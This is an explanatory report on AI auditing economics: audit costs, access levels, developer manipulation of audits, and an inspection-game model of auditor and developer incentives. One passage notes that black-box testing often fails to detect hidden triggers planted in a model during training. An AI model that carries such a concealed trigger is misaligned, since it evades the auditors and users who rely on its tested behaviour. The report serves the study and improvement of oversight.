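# Do limited budgets steer AI audits away from systems that are costly to evaluate?

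## AI audits and the claim that limited budgets favour cheap targets

In an AI audit, someone other than the developer examines an artificial intelligence system to find out what it can do or whether it meets a standard. The system is usually a language model, a program that produces text, code or actions. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer set by training it. In the testing part of an audit, called evaluation, the auditor gives the model tasks and measures the results, such as whether it can break into a computer network. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, lists four things an audit can examine besides the model: how a developer designs its training runs, to whom it releases a system, how well it guards the system against theft and misuse, and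 how the institutions around it make decisions.

Some writers use "audit" more strictly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for rigorous checks based on deep access to a company's non-public information. They hold that such auditing does not yet exist for the most capable systems, and they call what does exist third-party assessment. The broader sense suits a question about which systems anyone examines at all, because it includes light examinations as well as deep ones.

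Some AI systems cost far more to audit than others, so an auditor with a fixed budget can examine many that are cheap to audit or a few that are expensive. The concern is that auditors will tend to choose the cheap ones and neglect the systems that most need independent review.

### Who audits, and who pays

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues sort auditors mainly by who selects them. Public bodies are the most independent but are slow to shift resources. A public authority can also appoint outside experts. Firms that the audited company selects are flexible, but they have a reason to be lenient because they want to be hired again. Academic groups and non-profits also audit AI systems, often on their own initiative.

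Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that non-profits and government institutes together employed only perhaps a few hundred people full-time on the safety of the most capable systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, was much better resourced than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with the European Union and seven other countries, according to the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

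METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, gets most of its funding from donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that such philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to support the whole field, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund instead.

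Other auditors work for the company they examine, and this arrangement is about to become more common. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which each company would hire an independent external auditor to check its internal controls (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

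The concern that limited budgets favour cheap targets applies to auditors who spend their own budgets and decide where the money goes, which means academic groups, non-profits, state institutes and regulators. It does not apply to hired firms, because the client comes to the firm and pays for the audit, however much it costs. Even for auditors with their own budgets, the cost depends partly on the developer. A developer that gives METR free use of its model makes the model cheaper to audit, while one that insists on months of contract negotiation makes it more expensive.

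### Degrees of access

What an auditor can learn depends on how much access the developer gives it. Most outside evaluators get no more than a paying customer does, as Brundage and colleagues found. They send questions through an interface and read the answers, while the model's parameters stay on the developer's machines. This is called black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that AI systems are well suited to it because anyone with an account can query them repeatedly. However, an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding hidden triggers that a model's training may have planted, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

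An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while a closed model's developer keeps them private. An auditor can examine the internal activity behind each of an open-weight model's answers and retrain the model to see which abilities its safety training had hidden. The developer cannot refuse access, limit queries or swap in a different version mid-test. However, the auditor has to find computers to run the model on, and can seldom learn from the download what was in the training data or how the developer made its decisions.

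Developers of closed models sometimes grant inside access. Partial access might include a view of the model's written reasoning before it answers, or a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The fullest access covers the model's parameters, internal documents and interviews with staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than outside evaluators had received in earlier engagements. Access also depends on how much time evaluators get. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

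Finally, outsiders cannot reach some models at all, because the developer has not released them or uses them only inside the company. Auditors cannot examine such a model without the developer's permission, whatever their budget. So when a closed system goes unexamined, the reason may be that the developer refused access, which more money for auditors would not change.

### Large, closed and costly are different properties

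People who discuss this worry tend to conflate large, closed and costly systems. A large system has many parameters or, in looser usage, a large company behind it. A system is closed if its developer doesn't release its parameters. It is costly if a single adequate audit takes a lot of computing, staff time, expertise and effort to get access. These properties often coincide, but for any two of them, a system can have one without the other.

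A model can be large without being closed. Anyone could download BLOOM, a 2022 language model that was very large for its time, with 176 billion parameters.

Closed models are not always costly to evaluate. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), Stanford researchers ran the same long series of tests on 30 language models in 2022. Queries to one of OpenAI's closed models cost $85, while BLOOM and another large open-weight model used the most processor time, up to 4,200 hours. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that closed models are products built for ease of use and are often free or cheap, whereas running an open-weight model can require substantial computing power and expertise. That barrier is lower now that companies rent out popular open-weight models by the query.

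A small system can also be costly to evaluate. Some scientific models that simulate fluids or magnetic fields take twelve hours to train on a single chip. Testing one such design properly on a standard set of problems requires training it eighty times.

Capability is a fourth property, and it is more closely related to danger than size is. Brundage and colleagues define the most advanced systems by what they can do, arguing that capabilities bear more directly on risk than the computing power or money behind them. Capability is also a poor guide to the price of testing. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a comparison of twenty-six models, the cost of a run varied more than tenfold among those that scored close to the leader. Running costs can also be too small to matter to a budget. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that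 one medical evaluation cost $20.68 on the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $2.07 on the open-weight GLM-5, though neither figure includes the staff time that an audit needs.

### The argument in six steps

With the terms apart, the worry becomes an argument that one can check piece by piece:

1. The cost of an adequate audit differs greatly from one AI system to another.
2. The budget binds: it is too small to audit every system as often as it would take to deter violations.
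3. Auditors choose targets by yield per dollar, where yield is whatever an audit brings in by the auditor's own measure, such as violations found or harm prevented.
4. Yield per dollar is lower for large or closed systems.
5. So large or closed systems go unaudited.
6. That is harmful, because those systems carry much of the risk and because their developers take less care when they expect to be skipped.

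Simple arithmetic makes the argument persuasive. An auditor with $100,000 can run 100 audits at $1,000 each or two at $50,000 each. If one audit in ten finds a serious fault, whatever the target, the 100 cheap audits will find about ten faulty systems, while the two costly ones can find at most two. An auditor who has to show results to a donor, a minister or a journal editor therefore has a reason to prefer cheap targets.

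The same arithmetic shows that the fourth step is the argument's weakest, because it holds for an auditor who counts findings but may fail for one who weighs them by harm. A $50,000 audit is the better buy whenever it yields more than fifty times as much as a $1,000 audit. Suppose each cheap system has 10,000 users, each costly one has 50 million, and the auditor counts users protected from a fault. The hundred cheap audits then protect about 100,000 people, while the two costly audits protect ten million on average, a hundred times as many for the same money. These figures are invented, but systems do differ this much in reach, and an auditor who measures harm has no reason to prefer the cheap ones.

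The evidence for the other steps is uneven. The easiest to accept is that budgets limit what auditors can do. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, academic groups, government institutes and journalists who try to test AI agents now run out of money before technical means. Brundage and colleagues suspect that a shortage of time and resources is the greatest obstacle to rigorous work.

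How auditors choose is much less clear. Brundage and colleagues write that assessors set priorities by a system's expected risk and by how much they stand to learn, for example by trying a new kind of access. Neither criterion is the number of violations found per dollar, and both would draw an auditor towards the newest and most powerful systems. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that do such assessments, so this is partly the profession's description of itself. It may also fit specialists who work with the leading companies better than a university group that pays for its own queries.

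The last step of the argument makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that the skipped systems are the risky ones, which doesn't follow from their size or the cost of evaluating them. The second is that skipping them weakens deterrence, the compliance that comes from expecting an audit rather than from its findings. Apollo Research made the optimistic case that developers have more reason to be careful if they expect an audit and expect consequences for failing it. For skipped audits to reduce that incentive, developers must be able to tell that they won't be audited, and failing an audit must have consequences they want to avoid. The second condition is doubtful where audits are voluntary. Trump called the September accord "morally binding".

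### What counts as neglect

Auditors neglect a target when its share of their effort is smaller than its share of the harm that audits could prevent. A system that accounts for 60 per cent of that harm but receives 20 per cent of the effort is neglected, even if someone examines it every month. A minor update to a model that auditors have just examined thoroughly may receive no audit of its own without being neglected, because there is little left for an audit to prevent. Brundage and colleagues raise nearly the same concern when they discuss which systems an audit requirement should cover. They worry about systems that are more dangerous than the scrutiny they get would suggest.

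The definition counts only preventable harm because harm that an audit can't prevent gives no reason to spend more on audits. An audit can't prevent harm if the auditor has no test for it or the developer would ignore the result. Preventability is the hardest part of the definition to measure, so any finding of neglect has to rely on a proxy such as the number of users or a model's capability.

Auditors can neglect a system by auditing it superficially as well as by not auditing it at all. An auditor who cannot afford to examine a costly system adequately may run a short audit and publish it. The system is then counted as audited, so the number of audited models overstates how thoroughly they have been examined.

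### Tax and workplace safety as comparisons

AI auditing is too young to show how auditors behave over decades under tight budgets, but tax enforcement and workplace safety inspection are old enough. The US Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, both work within budgets set by Congress, and some of their targets cost far more to examine than others. Sending a low-income taxpayer a letter about one item on a return, for example, takes much less work than examining a multinational's accounts. Both agencies have kept records for decades of whom they examined and what they found, and economists have used these to estimate what happened afterwards. Stein and colleagues drew on nine other regimes, including aircraft certification, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts, but they were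 asking who should do the auditing, while tax and workplace safety bear on the choice of target.

Comparing AI audits with tax audits and workplace inspections can mislead in several ways. There are millions of taxpayers and workplaces but only a handful of leading AI developers. A tax authority has to sample, while AI auditors could in principle examine every leading developer, and each developer can watch closely what its few auditors do. AI systems also change quickly. A tax return for a given year stays as it was filed, but Brundage and colleagues say an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer alters the model or the software around it. A single audit is therefore useful for less time, and keeping a system under review costs more than the price of one examination suggests.

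Tax inspectors also have the legal power to demand records, while most AI auditors depend on the developer's goodwill for anything a customer can't see.

Tax audits and AI audits differ most in what the auditor is looking for. Tax law defines what a person owes, and an inspector can measure an audit's yield in dollars. AI auditors have no settled standard for what counts as a violation. Evaluators disagree about what makes a capability dangerous, and Brundage and colleagues found that the line between passing and failing is often implicit. Tax data can show how an agency behaves when it has a clear number to maximise, but an AI auditor has to choose the number first. A group that counts publishable findings will pick different targets from one that tries to estimate harm.

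## What makes one AI system cost more to audit than another

The argument starts with the claim that some AI systems cost much more to audit adequately than others. The cost includes computing for the tests, repeated runs to get reliable results, expert labour, the effort of getting access, and extra work if the developer resists. Only computing depends strongly on the model's size, while whether the model is closed mainly affects access and resistance.

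| Part of the cost | Grows with model size? | Grows if the model is closed? | What else drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Yes | No | How long the model works on each task, and the software around it |
| Repeated runs | Only because each run costs more | No | How erratic the model is and how rare the fault |
| Expert labour | No | Slightly | How hard the tasks are |
| Access | Only for open-weight models, which need hardware | Yes | The developer's terms |
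| Resistance | Partly | Yes | What the developer stands to lose |

### The computing bill

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies charge by the million tokens. The computing bill for a test is roughly the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. A larger model does more calculation for each token, which raises the price. The number of tokens depends on how long the model works. This number grows quickly when the model acts as an agent, planning, using tools such as a web browser, reading the results and trying again over many steps.

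The fullest public accounts come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that runs agents through standard tests and publishes the costs. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, using nine models and nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. That averages less than $2 per attempt, or about $500 per model per benchmark, but costs varied widely. Running one agent through GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and work with files, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch. This costs about $9,500 per agent, of which roughly $8,000 pays for the model's work and $1,320 for a second model that grades it.

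A model's size explains only part of the difference in cost. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but a company's price reflects its profit margin as well as the size of its model. Cost also depends on the software around the model, which controls when the model uses a tool and when it stops. In one comparison, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the choice of this software. Spending more does not reliably produce a better score. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent scored 40 per cent for $1,577 and another scored 42 per cent for $171.

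Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs each new model through a set of tests called the Intelligence Index, publishes the most regular cost figures for current models. Its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports a total cost of $8,708 for testing that model, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The firm's *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports $3,013 for an OpenAI model released the same month, on an earlier version of the tests. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 became the most expensive of 73 models to test, at $26.54 per task, with each task taking 44 minutes, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, also from Artificial Analysis. The firm gives no total for it, but the model wrote 275 million tokens at a list price of $40 per million, which comes to about $11,000 before counting the tokens it read. These figures cover only tests of general ability, which are at most one part of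 an audit.

The cost of testing a single model can vary with its settings. Claude Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, which control how much work it does on a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the highest setting used eleven times as many output tokens as the lowest and raised the model's score from 58 to 66.

### Repeated runs

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail it the next time, so a single run is weak evidence of its reliability. On one customer-service benchmark, success fell from 60 per cent on a single attempt to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed in all eight of eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the agent would have solved fewer than 2 per cent of tasks all eight times, so it must have solved some tasks dependably and others only occasionally. An auditor can't tell from one run which tasks are which. Running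 everything eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and that of PaperBench from $9,500 to more than $75,000.

Rare faults take many attempts to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 0.05. In September 2026 an average task in the Intelligence Index cost $3.26 on GPT-6 Astra and $0.72 on GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). At those prices, 3,000 attempts cost $9,780 on Astra and $2,160 on Sol. An auditor who spent $2,160 on each would have a 95 per cent chance of catching such a fault in Sol and slightly less than an even chance in Astra.

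Even if the auditor spends the same amount on every model, a higher cost per run therefore lowers the chance of detection, which deterrence depends on. The two models in the example scored within a point of each other. Both are closed and come from the same company, so the difference in cost isn't due to one being more secretive than the other.

### Why question sets shrink and agent tests do not

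Older benchmarks ask a model fixed questions and score each answer once. Testers have found ways to make them much cheaper. Perlitz and colleagues reanalysed the Stanford tests of 2022, which had cost about $100,000 for thirty models, and found that they could get nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another group cut a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2 per cent.

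These savings are possible because almost every model gets the easiest questions right and the hardest ones wrong, so the ranking depends on a small number in between. A random sample of 100 questions has a standard error of five percentage points for a model that answers half of them correctly. Testers can reduce this error by choosing questions that each represent a group of similar ones.

Perlitz and colleagues also proposed coarse-to-fine testing, in which the tester runs a short, cheap version of the test on every model, then a detailed, expensive version only on those that score near the top. An auditor could use this method to decide which models to examine fully.

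Agent tests can't be shortened nearly as much as tests made of fixed questions. One method keeps only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier attempts solved, since tasks that every agent passes or fails don't help compare agents. It cuts the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking. This would reduce the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 cost to roughly $11,000 to $20,000, whereas the savings possible on fixed questions would reduce it to $200 to $400. Each agent task is long and the tester must pay for all of it, and its outcome varies from run to run, so a small sample gives a noisy result.

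Some tests can barely be shortened because the model has to train other models as part of the task. One benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions gives an agent 24 hours on a chip for each competition, or 1,800 hours for a single pass. A pass with OpenAI's o1-preview as the agent cost about $5,500.

Shortened tests are also better suited to ranking models than to auditing them. All these methods preserve the order of the models, but an auditor usually wants to know whether one model has crossed a particular threshold. If every earlier model handled a dangerous request safely, that request is useless for ranking and a shortened test will drop it, even though it may expose a fault in the next model.

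### Why a cheap test gives only a lower bound

Testers save money by limiting how many tokens an agent may use. Until recently, a higher limit seldom changed the result, because agents got stuck early and never recovered. That has changed for hacking tasks, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI and the security company Irregular gave recent models much larger budgets than is usual in the field, with AISI allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models used the extra tokens productively, and they solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

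In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of between five and six percentage points per doubling. If the pattern held, the next such gain would take 100 million tokens and the one after that 200 million, doubling the cost each time for the same improvement.

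A single run at 50 million tokens still cost AISI only about $10 on average, and never more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $7,800 for one model. The low price of one run also makes the hidden capability more worrying, because a criminal can afford $60 too.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the finding to software engineering, mathematics and academic questions. On software tasks, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25 per cent. Agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it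 with fewer than 30 million tokens.

If a score is still rising when the tester stops the run, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. An auditor who finds no dangerous ability in a cheap test therefore can't conclude that the model lacks it. The underestimate is largest for the newest models, which gain more from extra computing than older ones. AISI estimated that agents using the leading models complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long 80 per cent of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million.

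A modest budget may be enough to test an older model whose score levels off early, but a test of a new model on the same budget would badly underestimate its ability. The cost of an adequate test therefore tends to rise with capability, although models of similar ability can differ widely in price per run. This also makes coarse-to-fine testing a less reliable way to choose which models to audit. A new model may do badly in the cheap first round only because it ran out of tokens, and then never get the long run that would have shown what it could do.

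Extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written, though AISI notes that results from METR suggest the gains may not hold for all software tasks. On a health benchmark, by contrast, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

### Falling prices and rising bills

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that the problem might look temporary. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks for Epoch AI, a research group, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later a newer model did it for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches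 it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later the decline slows to about fivefold a year.

The newest models have become more expensive to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that between April 2024 and November 2025 the price of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the leading models rose three- to eighteen-fold a year because those models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. Both trends can hold because the falling price is for an ability that some model already has, while the rising cost is for whichever model is best at the time.

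Evaluation costs continued to rise in jumps in 2026, but cheaper models followed closely. A full run of the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 on Claude Fable 5, compared with $4,970 on its predecessor, Opus 4.8 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*). Claude Fable 5.1 then cost 20 per cent more per task than Fable 5. But Claude Opus 5, released in July, outperformed Fable 5 on long office tasks at $17.79 a task against $22.30 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

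Testing also becomes more expensive as testers replace tests that models have mastered with harder ones. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task on one version of the index and $3.26 on a later version the same month, though the model's price per token had not changed. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed three tests, added two and upgraded three more, so costs from before and after that change are not comparable. Some of the apparent rise in the cost of testing new models therefore comes from harder tests.

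How much an auditor gains from the falling price depends on what they want to find out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it, $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. An auditor who wants to know what AI can do in general could wait and pay less. An auditor of one particular system gains much less from waiting, because the saving comes mostly from using a different model. GPT-6.2 Sol may match GPT-6 Astra's score without sharing its faults, so an auditor looking for Astra's faults must pay what OpenAI charges for Astra.

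Waiting for tests to get cheaper also makes their warnings less useful, because by then the ability itself is cheap and many more people can use it, including those who would misuse it. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimates that thorough and timely testing of new abilities might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. The UK institute could pay that out of its £66 million, but a university group could not afford to test the newest models this way.

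### Expert labour

Published accounts of testing costs mostly leave out staff time, although it can easily cost more than the computing. METR's RE-Bench is an exception that allows a rough estimate. It compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems, with up to eight hours for each. One pass by an agent needs between $140 and $840 of computing. The experts made 71 attempts, which at up to eight hours each would be as much as 568 hours of skilled work, or $56,800 at an assumed $100 an hour.

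The cost of expert labour depends on how hard the tasks have to be, not on the model's size or whether it is closed, and harder tasks are needed as models improve, which makes them harder to write. Most of this work is done only once, because auditors can compare any number of models with the standard the experts set. Adding a model to an existing test therefore costs mainly computing, whereas the full labour cost of a test made for one system's tools or safeguards falls on that system's audit. Auditors who reuse general tests can cover many models cheaply but will learn less about what is peculiar to each.

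### Why closed does not mean costly

Closed models are often cheap to query because the developer runs the computers and spreads their cost over millions of customers. To test a large open-weight model, an auditor has to pay for the hardware.

The Stanford tests of 2022 included two models of almost equal size. Queries to J1-Jumbo, a closed model with 178 billion parameters, cost $10,926. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion, was among the models that needed up to 4,200 hours of processor time. At $2.50 an hour, a 2026 rate for a high-end chip, 4,200 hours would cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough because the chips of 2022 were different, but it suggests that size affected cost more than openness did.

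Small open-weight models avoid the hardware problem. The best ones that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. When Gundlach and colleagues plotted scores against costs, open-weight models made up much of the cheap and middle range, while the highest scores mostly belonged to closed models. Models at the top of the range tend to be both closed and costly, probably because the most capable models are expensive to run and their developers keep them closed.

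### What an interface cannot show

Closed models are easy to query, but auditors can learn only a limited amount from the answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also need to see inside a model and read documents about how its developer built it. Later work has described more precisely what goes wrong without that access.

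A developer can change a model without telling anyone. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* gives the example of a test in which OpenAI's models had to say whether numbers were prime. Scores differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of nominally the same models. Developers also retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat the audit. An auditor who has downloaded a model can run the same version years later.

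An outsider who tests a model through an interface also can't tell whether the model itself produced the behaviour, because the developer may add hidden instructions to each question, filter the answers or pass some questions to a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards sent about 8 per cent of the tasks, mostly scientific questions, to the older Opus 4.8. The testers could count these cases because Anthropic had announced the mechanism. Otherwise they would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Testing the combination is right for an audit of the product, since it is what customers use, but not for an audit of what the model could do if someone got round the safeguards.

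Most interfaces also return only text, without the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word. Most methods for estimating how confident a model is in its answer need these probabilities. Auditors can't replace them by asking the model how confident it is, because its reply may not match them.

A closed model that is cheap to test superficially can still be expensive or impossible to audit adequately, because the developer's terms can rule out some tests. ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of its reasoning puzzles private so that developers can't train on them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have meant handing over the private puzzles. An auditor who runs an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't have to share the questions with the developer.

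### When developers resist

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) collects cases in which outside examiners ran into trouble. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation. In other cases, data that a company had promised or was required to share arrived late or not at all. Such obstruction takes up staff time, but a developer could also cheat in a way that more staff time would not reveal.

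*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer that behaves well during the audit and then swaps in a different model. For example, an auditor might check whether a bank's loan model approves two groups of applicants at the same rate. The auditor sends in some applications and records the answers. Afterwards the bank can change the model however it likes, as long as the new model gives the same answers to those applications. Otherwise the auditor could expose the swap by sending them again.

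How far the bank can then move the result depends on how flexible its model is. If the auditor knows that the model is a simple rule, such as a cut-off on income, a few well-chosen questions settle nearly all the other answers. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers at all, one answer reveals nothing about the next. Godinot and colleagues proved that in this case the range over which the bank can move the difference between the groups' approval rates is

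range = 2 − (*p* + *q*),

where *p* and *q* are the shares of each group's possible applications that the auditor tested. The greatest possible range is 2, because the difference can run from −1 to +1. Suppose the auditor tests a tenth of each group and finds equal approval rates. The range is then 1.8, so the bank could later favour either group by up to 90 percentage points without changing a single answer that the auditor saw.

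For a flexible model, the formula depends only on how many applications the auditor tests in each group, not on which ones, so no method of choosing them can do better than picking at random. The methods that need fewer applications on simple models give no extra protection on a flexible one. They also require the auditor to train many copies of the developer's model, which is expensive when the model is large.

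The proof applies to yes-or-no decisions on a finite set of inputs and assumes that the auditor sees only the model's answers. The full version requires a model that can fit any set of answers across all the inputs. Godinot and colleagues extended it to models that can fit arbitrary answers on a limited sample and remain accurate elsewhere, as many modern models can. They also ran experiments with four kinds of fairly small models on three datasets, testing a tenth of each. More flexible models gave the developer more room to manipulate the result, though the effect was weaker on data about reoffending.

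None of these experiments used language models, which write open-ended text and accept a practically unlimited range of inputs. If the result carried over to them, *p* and *q* would be close to zero, and an interface audit would give almost no protection against a later swap. Flexibility is also not quite the same as size. Even simple models could fit records of only 395 students, and they became harder to audit.

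Random sampling is still a cheap way to measure the model that the developer presents, but it can't provide assurance about the model that customers get afterwards. Asking more questions barely improves that assurance while the auditor can test only a small share of the inputs. Access to the parameters would help more, since an auditor with a copy can check whether the developer is still running the same model. Godinot and colleagues hoped that their result would persuade regulators to demand more than access to an interface.

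## The inspection game with one auditor and one developer

In the simplest case that game theorists have studied, with one auditor and one developer, an AI system that costs more to audit is audited just as often as a cheaper one, but its developer commits violations more often. This holds until audits cost so much that the auditor stops auditing altogether.

Theorists call this case the inspection game and developed it in the 1960s for arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes later applications to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

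In every version of the inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows rules it has an incentive to break. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish this from quality control, where faults are accidental.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

Suppose a developer has promised to run a safety test before each release and can save money by skipping it. The auditor decides whether to audit, and neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own. A developer that skips the test gains *g* if the auditor misses the violation and loses *f* if the auditor catches it. The auditor gains *r* from catching a violation and pays *c* for each audit.

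| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | Auditor −*c*, developer 0 | Auditor *r* − *c*, developer −*f* |
| Auditor does not audit | Auditor 0, developer 0 | Auditor 0, developer *g* |

The parameter *r* is how much more the auditor values catching a violation than missing it. We assume for now that *r* is larger than *c*.

Neither side can settle on one action. If the developer always complied, the auditor would save money by never auditing. The developer would then gain by violating, which would make audits worthwhile, and regular audits would make the developer comply again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that when preferences are circular like this, in the only equilibrium both sides use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

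Let *p* be the probability of an audit. A developer that violates gains *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *f* with probability *p*, while one that complies gets nothing. The two choices are equally good when

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pf* = 0, so *p* = *g*/(*g* + *f*).

Let *v* be the probability of a violation. An auditor who audits gains *r* with probability *v* and pays *c* in any case, while one who stays at home gets nothing. These choices are equally good when

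*vr* − *c* = 0, so *v* = *c*/*r*.

People choose at random only between options they value equally. The audit rate therefore has to make the developer indifferent between complying and violating, so it depends only on the developer's payoffs. Likewise, the violation rate has to make the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so it depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

This applies even if neither side chooses at random, because over many releases *v* can be the share in which the developer skips the test and *p* the share that the auditor checks.

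### What a higher audit cost changes

Suppose *g* = 1, *f* = 3 and *r* = 20. The audit rate is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, as long as auditing is worthwhile at all.

| Cost of an audit | Audit rate | Violation rate | Violations that the auditor misses, per release | Average spending per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 2.50 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

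When the cost of an audit rises from 2 to 10, the auditor first cuts back, because an audit brings in only 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average. Once the audit rate drops below 0.25, the developer gains by violating and does so more often, until half of all audits find a violation. An audit then brings in 10 on average, which covers its cost, so the auditor is willing to return to the old rate.

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, found the same pattern in a model of income tax. Some people with high incomes report low ones, and the tax agency decides how many of the low reports to audit. When audits cost more, more people cheat, but each low report is as likely to be audited as before. The total number of audits rises because there are more low reports.

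We can't tell from the number of audits whether high costs are doing harm. In the example, the auditor examines the developer just as often at a cost of 10 as at a cost of 2 and spends five times as much on it, yet violations are five times as common. High costs are therefore harmful here, as the argument that costly systems go unaudited claims, even though they don't reduce the number of audits. Audits stop only when *c* exceeds *r*, as at a cost of 25, because an audit is then not worth its cost to the auditor even if a violation is certain. The developer then always violates.

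If some developers are always honest, auditing stops being worthwhile at a lower cost. Graetz and colleagues assumed that some taxpayers report truthfully however likely an audit is, and that the agency can't tell who they are. Suppose that only one AI developer in four would ever violate and that the auditor doesn't know which. An audit then brings in at most 0.25 × 20 = 5 on average, so it is worthwhile only up to a cost of 5 instead of 20. At a cost of 10, the developers willing to violate would do so every time and never be audited. At a cost of 2, audits continue and the overall violation rate is still 0.1, so the developers willing to violate do so 40 per cent of the time.

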